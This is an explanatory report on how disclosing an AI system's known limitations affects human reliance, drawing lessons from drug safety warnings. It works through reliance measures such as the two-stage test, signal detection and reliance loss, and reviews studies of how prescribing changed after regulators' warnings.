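# How Disclosing an AI System's Known Limitations Changes Human Reliance: Lessons from Drug Risk Warnings

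## What is a limitation disclosure, and why compare it with a drug warning?

A limitation disclosure is any statement to users of an AI system, or to the organisations that deploy it, about where, how often or why the system fails. For example, OpenAI warns on its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that the chatbot is "not always right", that it can invent quotes, studies and citations (which AI developers call hallucinations), and that it cannot reliably determine whether an AI wrote a given text. The company advises readers to treat an answer as a first draft and to check anything important.

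Suppose a student who has read the page asks ChatGPT for ten books on a medieval war, and two of the titles it gives do not exist. The student may ignore the notice and copy all ten into the bibliography, or spend an hour looking the titles up and keep the eight that exist. Or the student may decide that ChatGPT is no good for references and stop using it, which avoids the two false titles but also loses the eight real ones. OpenAI's wording is the same in all three cases, so judging the disclosure requires finding out what people did after reading it.

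Medicine has a long record of how people respond to warnings. Gianutsos (2026) describes an early case in *Law*, a course for pharmacists. The antibiotic chloramphenicol can cause fatal bone marrow failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, first made milder changes to the drug's label. Doctors kept using the drug inappropriately, and in 1961 the agency adopted a more prominent warning, a forerunner of the boxed warnings on drug labels today.

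### Reliance and how it goes wrong

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, so the student who cites a title from the list relies on ChatGPT, whatever the student thinks of it. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, as when one of the two invented titles ends up in the bibliography. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite knowing enough to act differently. Underreliance means rejecting the system, or not using it, when it is right and would have helped. For example, a student might strike out a real and useful book because it came from a chatbot.

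Calibrated reliance means following the system more often when it is right than when it is wrong, at a rate that suits the stakes. In the student's case, this means keeping seven or eight of the real titles and at most one of the false ones. Collapsed reliance means using the system less whether it is right or wrong, so that useful help is lost along with the errors, as when the student throws out the whole list.

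Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 research synthesis for Microsoft, set out the possible outcomes of a single decision in a grid, which looks like this in simplified form:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Useful help | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Error avoided |

A good disclosure turns overreliance into avoided errors and leaves the top row mostly unchanged. When reliance collapses, people move to the right-hand column in both rows. Total use can drop in either case, so usage figures alone cannot show that a warning worked.

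A weakness of the grid is that it classifies each decision by its outcome. Passi and colleagues quote an example from Fok and Weld (2023) in which a person gets a task right 60% of the time and an AI gets it right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI acts sensibly, but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, the grid classifies the decision as overreliance. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish grading the outcome from grading the strategy, which means asking whether the user could expect the AI to do better on that task. Calibrated reliance is closer to grading the strategy because it describes a pattern across many outputs.

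How much someone should rely on an AI system also depends on the consequences of an error. One false title in a private reading list wastes a trip to the library, but a false citation in a court filing is much more serious. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that did not exist. Researchers mostly call this family of ideas "appropriate reliance", but they have not agreed on a definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sorted 22 experiments into three views of what the term means.

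### Trust, doubt and checking

Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it without acting on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but intentions become behaviour only when circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may also have little trust in a system and still have to use it. If users report less trust in a survey after a warning, that is therefore weak evidence that they rely on the system any differently.

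After reading a warning, a person may doubt an answer and check it before deciding whether to use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) calls these two steps skepticism and verification. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need a check, and verification is comparing the answer with another source. Neither guarantees the other. The student may suspect a title but cite it anyway because the essay is due at midnight. Or the student may search for it, find a real book with a similar name, and wrongly conclude that the citation is correct. The student may also reject a suspicious title without looking it up, which is the most direct way for a warning to make reliance collapse.

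Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly. When a warning has no effect in a study that doesn't measure doubt directly, the experimenters usually cannot tell whether people failed to doubt, failed to check, or checked and missed the error, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and found that disuse was often caused by false alarms. Lee and See illustrated misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. They also argued that trust should have "functional specificity", meaning that a person trusts each function of a machine according to what that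 function can do. A disclosure that names particular weaknesses is meant to produce this kind of trust.

### Three kinds of disclosure

Limitation disclosures differ in how precisely they identify where the system makes errors. A general disclaimer, such as the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" at the foot of the chat window, gives no detail beyond the fact that the system can be wrong. Every user can see this line and read it in a second, but it accompanies right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users tell which is which.

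A targeted disclosure names the tasks, inputs or users for which the system fails more often. Developers tend to put these in help pages and technical documentation, where people must look for them. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* lists conditions that make hallucinations more likely: an ambiguous question, very complex or specific details, or an answer that depends on recent information. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, a help page for its chatbot, warns of errors about current events and of quotes that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. Some targeted disclosures appear in a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses and limits. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model from 2026, gives March 2026 as the date the model's knowledge ends, but adds that it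 may end in January 2025 in some domains, which the passage does not name.

A targeted disclosure is more useful when the reader can recognise the situation it names. A teacher who learns that ChatGPT cannot identify AI-written essays knows not to ask it whether a student's essay was written by AI. Google Cloud's documentation for business users of Gemini lists "edge cases" as a limitation, meaning rare situations that the training data barely cover. This describes the technology accurately and specifically, but few users know what the training data cover, so few can tell when they have an edge case.

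A case-level disclosure is a signal about one particular output, placed in the answer itself. Passi and colleagues describe several forms: a confidence score, coloured highlighting on the words that the model was least likely to generate, and an opening such as "I'm not sure, but…". The user need not remember a warning or recognise a category, because the signal comes with the doubtful output. The signal is useful only to the extent that it tracks errors. Ibrahim and colleagues, writing in 2025, judged that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could not yet produce reliable estimates of their own uncertainty. A user who follows a badly tuned signal will check answers that are correct and miss errors in others.

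One document may mix these kinds of disclosure. The OpenAI help page opens with a general disclaimer, then gives targeted ones about citations and authorship. An experimenter who tests "a warning" therefore has to report exactly which words participants saw, and where.

### How drug warnings work

Drug companies test a drug in clinical trials before the FDA approves it, but some harms become apparent only when many people take the drug, or take it for a long time. Gianutsos cites a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. The researchers counted 123 later safety events: 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first such event was 4.2 years.

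A safety advisory is a regulator's notice to prescribers or the public about a drug risk. The FDA writes its advisories for both patients and health professionals, posts them online as *Drug Safety Communications*, and sends email alerts to subscribers. Regulators can issue an advisory while the evidence is still uncertain. In February 2022, for instance, the FDA announced that it was investigating a possible increase in deaths among patients taking the lymphoma drug Ukoniq.

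Letters reach prescribers more directly. The FDA's 2014 guidance *Dear Health Care Provider Letters* describes mailings that usually come from the manufacturer and sometimes from the agency itself. It recommends at most two pages, with the purpose, the new information and any action the reader should take near the top. The mailing list should cover everyone likely to prescribe, dispense or administer the drug, as well as those who may see patients harmed by it without prescribing it, such as emergency departments. A letter about an Alzheimer's drug, for example, should go to neurologists, psychiatrists, geriatricians and internists. The FDA advises against vague words such as "rare" and accepts well-supported figures, such as a doubling in how often a reaction occurs.

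A label change is more lasting. The label here is the prescribing information, a long technical document for doctors and pharmacists. The FDA can require it to include new warnings, new dosing advice or a list of which patients should not take the drug. Some drugs also come with a Medication Guide, a plainer text for patients.

The boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA requires on a drug label. According to Gianutsos, it has no more than 20 lines of bullet points inside a box, under a bold capitalised heading that contains the word "WARNING" and the subject of the risk. The FDA uses it when a reaction is so serious that prescribers must weigh it against the benefit before prescribing, when careful use can prevent or reduce the harm, or when the drug is safe only under restricted distribution. More than 400 products now carry one. The FDA has no fixed risk threshold for requiring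 a boxed warning, so it makes a judgement based on trials, reports from practice, and expert opinion.

Prescribers are the main audience for the box, but in one study that Gianutsos cites, hospital doctors had limited knowledge of which drugs carried boxed warnings and what the warnings contained. Pharmacists and patients see the box too. Gianutsos imagines a woman who notices that her father's medicine has a boxed warning about increased deaths among elderly patients with dementia, and who returns to the pharmacy counter to ask what she should do.

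Withdrawal takes the drug off the market, so it works even on people who read no warnings. The FDA withdrew Ukoniq's approval in June 2022, four months after the first advisory. Regulators do not always move through these measures in order. Of the 61 boxed warnings in the study above, only eight followed an earlier safety communication. Regulators can also reverse a measure, as the FDA did in August 2020 when it removed a boxed warning about amputations from the diabetes drug canagliflozin.

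### What the two fields share

In both fields, people are already using a helpful but fallible product when they are warned about it, and the warning's value depends on what they do next. A doctor, like the student, can carry on as before, take extra care with the cases at risk, or stop using the product. In medicine, extra care may mean choosing patients more carefully or monitoring them with tests.

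The comparison has limits. A doctor usually interprets a drug warning for the patient, while a chatbot user often reads the notice and decides alone. The user can check a doubtful citation before relying on it, but a doctor often cannot know in advance which patients will react badly to a drug. The FDA must approve the text of a boxed warning, whereas AI developers write most of their own disclosures, subject to any legal requirements. Developers also replace AI models within months, so a statement about a model's failures goes out of date faster than one about a drug. For these reasons, the percentage drop in prescribing after a drug warning does not predict the percentage drop in chatbot use after a disclosure. The drug record is better evidence of the ways people can respond to a warning, including ways its writers did not want.

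The main dangers among those reactions are spillover and substitution. Spillover is a warning's effect on people, products or uses it did not name, and it is the central issue in the dispute over the warnings on antidepressants for young people. Substitution is a switch from what people were using to something else, or to nothing, which may be worse.

Gianutsos recounts the history of droperidol, which doctors had used since 1970 against nausea and vomiting after surgery. In 2001, after reports of dangerous heart rhythms, the FDA required a boxed warning with instructions to try other treatments first and to monitor the patient's heart before the dose and for two to three hours after it. Hospitals switched to alternatives that needed less monitoring, and droperidol almost disappeared from their pharmacies. Critics then pointed out that most of the patients who died had received between 25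 and 250 milligrams, when the usual dose against nausea was 0.625 to 1.25 milligrams. Independent reviewers judged the low dose about as safe and effective as the alternatives. The FDA kept the warning, but explained that the warning applied only to the doses in the package insert, which began at 2.5 milligrams, and that the agency had not assessed the lower dose. Some emergency departments later started using the drug again.

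## How can calibrated reliance be told apart from collapsed reliance?

Calibrated and collapsed reliance can produce the same usage figures. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case in which an AI is right on two thirds of questions and people follow it on two thirds of questions. People who follow all of its right advice and correct all of its wrong advice get every answer right. People who follow all of its wrong advice and only half of its right advice get one third right. To tell these groups apart, an experimenter needs to know what each person would have answered alone and whether the AI was right.

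### The two-stage test

Experimenters usually tell calibrated reliance from collapsed reliance by asking each question twice. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Suppose the task is to judge whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. If the person and the AI both answer "genuine", the final answer is not evidence of reliance, because the person would probably have given it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as something researchers cannot infer from agreement. They can measure it only when the person's first answer differs from the AI's, because the person then has to choose between the two.

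Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran this test with 400 online participants and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, with a small bonus for good answers at both stages. On the logic questions, 87% of the answers remained after the researchers removed those where the participant's first answer matched the AI's. Each remaining answer counts as overreliance, underreliance, helpful reliance (switching to the AI's answer and doing better) or correct self-reliance (keeping a first answer that switching would not have improved).

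Bo and colleagues calculate two rates from these counts, and a ratio from the rates:

- Rate of following helpful advice = helpful reliance ÷ (helpful reliance + underreliance)
- Rate of resisting harmful advice = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)
- Appropriate reliance ratio = rate of following helpful advice ÷ (1 − rate of resisting harmful advice)

The ratio's denominator is the rate at which people follow harmful advice, so a ratio of 1 means that they follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong.

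The two rates come from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Schemmer and colleagues count only disagreements in which either the person or the AI was right. Bo and colleagues also count a switch from one wrong option to another as overreliance. The difference matters on a five-option logic question but disappears when there are only two options.

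### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The AI is right on 80 of them, so the person's first answer is right on the other 20. Without a warning, the person follows the AI 90% of the time, regardless of whether it is right. The person then gets 72 answers right by following correct advice and 2 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 74.

Now suppose that a blunt warning makes the person doubt the AI in general, so they follow only 50% of its advice, whether right or wrong. They get 40 answers right by following the advice and 10 by resisting it, or 50 in total. If a selective warning instead leads them to follow 85% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, they get 68 answers right by following and 14 by resisting, or 82 in total.

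Both warnings reduce overreliance. The person adopts 18 wrong answers without a warning, 10 after the blunt one and 6 after the selective one. An experimenter who measured only overreliance would call both warnings a success, although the blunt one reduces the number of correct answers by 24 and the selective one increases it by 8. Measuring only how often the person follows the AI would not be enough either. After the selective warning the person follows it in 74 cases out of 100, but someone who followed it indiscriminately in 74% of cases would get only about 64 answers right.

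A targeted disclosure could produce the selective pattern. Suppose it covers one type of hotel review, which accounts for 26 of the 100 disagreements. The AI is right in 12 of those 26 and in 68 of the other 74. A person who keeps their first answer on that type and follows the AI on everything else will follow 85% of the right advice (68 of 80) and 30% of the wrong advice (6 of 20).

### Why the ratio misleads, and what signal detection adds

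A warning that nearly ends the use of a good system can get the best score on the appropriate reliance ratio. The selective warning scores 2.8 (85 ÷ 30) and the blunt one scores 1, so the ratio ranks these two correctly. But a person who has almost stopped using the AI, and follows 10% of its right advice and 2% of its wrong advice, scores 5 while getting only about 28 answers right: 8 by following and just under 20 by resisting. A very small rate of following wrong advice inflates the ratio, and a rate of zero makes it impossible to calculate.

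Signal detection theory avoids this problem by separating two things that the ratio mixes: how well people tell right advice from wrong, and how willing they are to follow advice at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it by treating right advice as the signal and wrong advice as noise. They call the share of right advice that people follow the hit rate (H) and the share of wrong advice that they follow the false alarm rate (F). Sensitivity, written d′, and the threshold, written c, are then:

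d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes 1.04 and 30% becomes −0.52. After the selective warning, d′ is therefore 1.04 − (−0.52), or 1.56. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

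| Behaviour | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct answers | Ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 90% | 74 | 1 | 0 | −1.28 |
| Blunt warning | 50% | 50% | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective warning | 85% | 30% | 82 | 2.8 | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| Near-total rejection | 10% | 2% | 28 | 5 | 0.77 | 1.67 |

The blunt warning moves the threshold but leaves sensitivity at zero, which is collapsed reliance in these terms. The selective warning raises sensitivity. The person who has almost stopped using the AI has some sensitivity (d′ = 0.77), but a threshold so high that the sensitivity is nearly useless. With the same sensitivity and the best possible threshold, that person would follow about 99% of the right advice and 92% of the wrong advice, and would get about 80 answers right instead of 28. An experimenter therefore has to report both sensitivity and threshold.

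Some researchers instead measure appropriate reliance by adding up the right advice people follow and the wrong advice they reject. This total can rise simply because people follow a mostly accurate AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart.

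### When a fall in reliance does more harm

If people follow the AI at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, the effect of a fall in that rate depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. After a fall of 40 percentage points, as in the example, people give 8 fewer correct answers per 100 disagreements if the AI is right in 60% of them, 24 fewer if it is right in 80%, and 36 fewer if it is right in 95%. The number of correct answers lost per 100 disagreements is the fall in percentage points multiplied by (2p − 1), where p is the AI's accuracy in disagreements.

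Across all questions, including those on which the AI and the person agree, the loss in accuracy is the fall in reliance multiplied by the gap between the AI's accuracy and the person's. Two of the older experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed show how much this gap can vary. In a 2019 test with fake hotel reviews, a simple text classifier was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. A uniform fall in reliance of 40 percentage points would mean about 14 fewer correct answers per 100 reviews. In a 2021 test in which people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, the AI scored 84% and people 88%, so the same fall would mean one or two more correct answers per 100. A general warning that did no harm with a weak model can therefore lead to many more wrong answers when the developer replaces the model with a better one.

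People may also follow too little advice before anyone warns them. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about skin lesions, deepfakes, news headlines and other material. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4 and a threshold of about 0.6. The AI was right in roughly 62% of disagreements, so people would have been right in about 62% of these cases if they had always followed it, instead of about 52%. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that overreliance is the main problem. The experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used systems no newer than ChatGPT 3.5, so the figures do not describe how people treat today's chatbots.

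The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes the threshold as the product of a function that relates costs and benefits to the possible outcomes. Suppose that adopting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose. If each rejected right answer counts as 1 unit of harm, the 100 disagreements produce 188 units without a warning, 140 after the blunt warning and 72 after the selective one. The blunt warning now reduces harm, although never following the AI would reduce it further, to 80 units.

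Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong should reject all of it once adopting an error is more than four times as harmful as rejecting good advice, because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong. Someone with the selective warning's d′ of 1.56 should also become more cautious as adopting an error becomes more harmful. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the best threshold is −0.89, at which the person follows about 95% of the right advice and 54% of the wrong advice. If adopting an error is ten times as harmful, the best threshold is 0.59, and the person follows about 58% of the right advice and 9% of the wrong advice. A large fall in use is therefore not always a collapse. In these tests, people who reject the AI's advice go back to their own first answer, but outside the laboratory the harm from rejecting it depends on what they use instead.

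### Following too often, or in the wrong cases?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the same two problems by what they cost. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who knows how reliable the AI and the person are in each kind of case and always picks the better bet. The comparison uses four scores:

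- The **baseline** is the better result of always following the AI and never following it. In the 100 disagreements, this is 80.
- The **benchmark** is what the rational decision-maker would score with all the available information. If the only clue is whether a review belongs to the named type, this is 82.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the best score that the rational decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
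- The **actual score** is what the person achieves.

Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments.

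Without a warning, the person in the example follows the AI 90% of the time and scores 74. The best possible score at that rate is about 81, so the person loses about 1 answer by following too often (the reliance loss) and 7 by following in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss). After the blunt warning, the person follows the AI 50% of the time, and the best possible score drops to about 62. The reliance loss, now from following too rarely, grows to about 20 answers, and the discrimination loss grows to about 12. The blunt warning was meant to reduce over-reliance, which was the smaller problem, but it increased both losses.

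The usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, would have misled the experimenter. Without a warning, the person makes 18 errors of overreliance and 8 of underreliance, which suggests that less reliance would help. But a person who cannot tell which advice is wrong would get the best score, 80, by following the AI every time. Guo and colleagues identify this kind of contradiction in published studies where a team does worse than the AI alone, a sign of underreliance, even though most of its errors come from accepting bad advice.

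Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a 2021 experiment in which explanations failed to improve people's decisions on law school logic questions. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had suspected that the explanations made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, which a warning to trust it less would not fix. In the 2019 hotel review experiment, telling people the AI's accuracy produced about the same reliance loss as highlighting words in the review with a heatmap, but a smaller discrimination loss.

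The reanalysis also shows that the two-stage test, by asking for a first answer, changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In a 2021 experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice came closer to the right level of reliance than people who saw it immediately. Bo and colleagues defend asking for a first answer because paid participants who see the advice immediately have less reason to think, which can inflate overreliance. But many chatbot users also ask before they have thought about the question, so a two-stage test may underestimate how much they rely on the answer.

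Guo and colleagues' method also has practical limits. It covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not suit a numerical estimate that falls between the two. When every case is a different text, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on that exact case, so they have to estimate upper and lower bounds for the benchmark.

### What most studies measure instead

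Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance across 22 studies, and these views classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a person and an AI both mistake a fake hotel review for a genuine one. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, under which this is overreliance, even though the person would have made the same mistake alone. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, under which it is not overreliance. The remaining two took the "dominance" view, which classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Under that view, the case would be "detrimental reliance".

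Thirteen of the studies measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance, and an experimenter needs both measures to detect a collapse. The overreliance figure also depends on the denominator. The review's formula divides overreliance errors by all disagreements, which gives 18% for the person without a warning, while dividing by the 20 cases of wrong advice gives 90%. Twenty of the studies tested lay people or crowdworkers, often on tasks outside their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

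Self-reported trust is easier to collect than any of these measures, but it is much less informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in what they did. Even if the correlation were perfect, an overall rating would not show whether someone follows right advice more often than wrong advice. After a warning, the average rating could fall by the same amount in a group that had learned where the AI fails and in a group that had merely lost confidence in it. Confidence ratings can also mislead. Bo and colleagues found that in some conditions people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one.

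Even behaviour is hard to score when people use chatbots. A user may accept one paragraph of an answer, rewrite another and ask three follow-up questions, so there is no single moment of acceptance or rejection. Partial acceptance also occurs in the simpler bean-jar task, where someone might guess 600, see advice of 800 and settle halfway, at 700. Bo and colleagues counted reliance in 80% of trials when any movement towards the advice qualified, in 61% when people had to move more than halfway, and in 33% when they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

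For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version and tracking how the AI's influence changes over a conversation. For personal advice, which often has no correct answer, they would check whether users achieved their goals, waiting days or weeks if necessary. For facts that can be checked, they propose planting errors in the AI's output, comparing how often people rely on correct and incorrect statements, and recording whether people check the sources.

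## How much do drug warnings change prescribing, and which features matter?

Researchers who study drug warnings rarely know which prescriptions were right for the patient, so they cannot calculate how often doctors followed good and bad advice. They usually have only a count of prescriptions before and after the warning. Prescribing tends to fall after a warning, but the change ranges from none to a drop of more than half. Much of this variation seems to depend on what regulators ask doctors to do and how the request reaches them.

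### How an interrupted time series works

An interrupted time series compares prescribing after a warning with what the earlier trend would have predicted. Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, used the method on antipsychotics, which doctors often give to people with dementia to calm distressed behaviour. In March 2004 UK regulators warned prescribers that two of these drugs increased the risk of stroke. For each quarter from 2001 to early 2011, the researchers worked out what share of patients with dementia at 87 Scottish general practices had an antipsychotic prescription. They then fitted a line that could jump and bend at the date of the warning. In simplified form, leaving out a second warning in 2009, the equation is:

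share = a + b × (quarters since the start) + c × (0 before the warning, 1 after) + d × (quarters since the warning)

- The starting level, a, was 13.9% of patients.
- The prior trend, b, was a rise of 0.61 percentage points per quarter.
- The change in level, c, was an immediate fall of 5.94 points.
- The change in trend, d, was −0.54 points per quarter, so the later trend was 0.61 − 0.54, or 0.07. The rise had almost stopped.

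If the old trend had continued, about 24% of patients would have had a prescription a year after the drop. The fitted line is at about 16%, a third lower. Comparing only the average for roughly three years before the warning with the average for three years after it would show a drop of little more than one percentage point, because the low figures of 2001 and 2002 pull down the earlier average. When prescribing is already falling, the same comparison overstates the warning's effect, because it includes a decline that would have happened anyway.

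How often studies find that drug warnings had their intended effect depends partly on the method they use. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 articles on warnings in several countries. Of the 25 simple before-and-after analyses, 18 reported the intended effect, compared with 11 of the 27 interrupted time series. Another 11 of the time series reported mixed results.

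A control series helps to remove the influence of other events by tracking people or places that share most of the same influences but did not get the warning. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, preferred to use a country whose regulator had issued no similar advisory within 12 months, and otherwise used an earlier period without one. If prescriptions end up 16% below the predicted level in the warned country and 2% below it in the control country, the estimated effect is a fall of 14%. The researchers tried to avoid control countries where doctors might hear about the foreign warning, because if prescribing there also changes, the comparison will hide part of the effect.

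Even a good control does not isolate the effect of the warning. Newspapers may report the risk on the same day, and professional bodies may publish their own guidance the same month. These events affect the warned group and not the control, so the estimate includes their effects as well as the warning's. If the news breaks months before the official warning, doctors may have cut back already, and that early fall becomes part of the prior trend in the model. Piening and colleagues found no study that could rule out such confounding and called for more attention to media coverage in particular.

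Timing can also make a warning's effect hard to isolate. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, found that use of the drug fell after the FDA announced a boxed warning in March 2020, just as the Covid-19 pandemic was disrupting ordinary medical care.

### What the broad reviews found

Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey (2012) reviewed about 20 years of studies on FDA warnings. Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. Warnings about a specific drug led to particularly large falls in prescribing. When the FDA repeated a warning, the effect tended to be larger but slower, and it showed up more in new prescriptions than in continuing ones. The articles that Piening and colleagues reviewed contain a similar case. Letters to US doctors in 1995 and 1996 about cisapride, a stomach drug that can disturb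 the heart's rhythm, had no measurable effect, but the letters sent from 1998 onwards had one.

Warning letters also had uneven results in the Netherlands. *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on drug use in ambulatory care* (Piening, Reber and colleagues, 2012) examined 58 of them. Short-term prescribing was lower after 28 letters, and long-term use changed after only 20. The average long-term reduction was 26.7%.

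The largest averages come from the UK. Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, found 40 studies of 25 warnings and withdrawals. Where the data allowed, they reanalysed the figures with one method, comparing prescribing after 12 months with the level that the earlier trend predicted:

| Regulator's action | Average change in targeted prescribing | 95% confidence interval |
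|---|---|---|
| Withdrew the drug | −78% | −60% to −96% |
| Restricted or changed the approved uses | −34% | −12% to −55% |
| Told prescribers to "be aware" of a risk | −11% | −8% to −15% |
| Used a direct letter | −47% | −27% to −68% |
| Used a drug bulletin | −13% | −6% to −20% |

The figure for withdrawals is below 100% partly because regulators phased out one painkiller, co-proxamol, over two years. The last two rows group the same evidence by how the message was sent. Letters may look better than bulletins because regulators use them for more serious news. When Weatherburn and colleagues looked only at restrictions or changes in approved use, the figure was still higher for letters (42%) than for bulletins (17%), but the confidence intervals overlapped. Even within this group, regulators may have sent letters about the more alarming risks.

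A few of the studies also followed patients' health. Across seven outcomes, the harms that regulators wanted to prevent fell by an average of 10%, and unintended harms rose by 7%. Prescribing of substitute drugs rose by 28%, which matters a great deal if the substitutes have their own risks.

Morrow and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They used prescription records instead of published studies to examine 24 advisories issued in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US between 2009 and 2015. For the 20 advisories without dose advice, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% over the following 11 months (confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%), while prescriptions in the control series barely changed.

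Results varied widely around the average. Before adjustment for controls, the change in prescriptions ranged from a 29% fall for the diabetes drug pioglitazone, after a warning about bladder cancer, to a 5.5% rise for methylphenidate, after a warning about sexual side effects. After adjustment, prescriptions fell by more than 10% in only five of the 20 cases.

The other four advisories did contain advice about the dose, and together they had no clear effect. After the FDA's 2013 advisory on the sleeping pill zolpidem, doctors moved towards lower strengths, as the agency had advised, but the average quantity dispensed went up. The total amount of the drug ended up about 18% higher than expected.

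Publication bias may explain part of the gap between these results and the UK averages. A study that finds a large fall in prescribing is easier to publish than one that finds no change, and Weatherburn and colleagues could only use published studies. Of their 40 studies, 26 covered four classes of medicine, whereas the advisories in the 2022 study covered 19. The UK sample also contained several major restrictions on who should receive a drug, while the 2022 sample contained only one. However, Morrow and colleagues excluded advisories that had another intervention within six months, which makes their estimates cleaner but leaves out cases in which regulators acted repeatedly. Their 5.8% is therefore a better guide to the effect of a single ordinary advisory than to the effect of a sustained campaign.

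### A small fall can be the right one

None of these averages measures whether a warning worked. Suppose a warning applies to 3% of the people who take a drug. If every doctor follows it perfectly, total prescribing falls by 3%, which may be too little to detect. If total prescribing falls by 20% instead, the warning did not apply to at least 17 of every 20 patients who lost the drug. A review would count the 20% fall as the larger effect, even though it is closer to a collapse in reliance on the drug.

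*Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* (Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues, 2018) examined the effect of a warning about mirabegron, a drug for overactive bladder, using data from 7,408 practices, almost all of those in England. In September 2015 European regulators wrote to health professionals that patients with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure should not take the drug. Before the letter, mirabegron's share of bladder prescriptions was rising by 0.294 percentage points a month. After it, the share kept rising, by about 0.258 points a month. The share fell immediately in 1.8% of practices and rose immediately in 1.9%.

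This could mean that doctors ignored the letter, or that they stopped the drug only for the few patients at risk. Moriarty and colleagues could not tell which, because they had just the totals for each practice. They suggested that doctors might have been reluctant to switch patients because the letter recommended no alternative, and the other drugs for the condition can cause constipation, dizziness and confusion, especially in older people. Mirabegron was also a second-line treatment, so many patients had probably tried another drug already.

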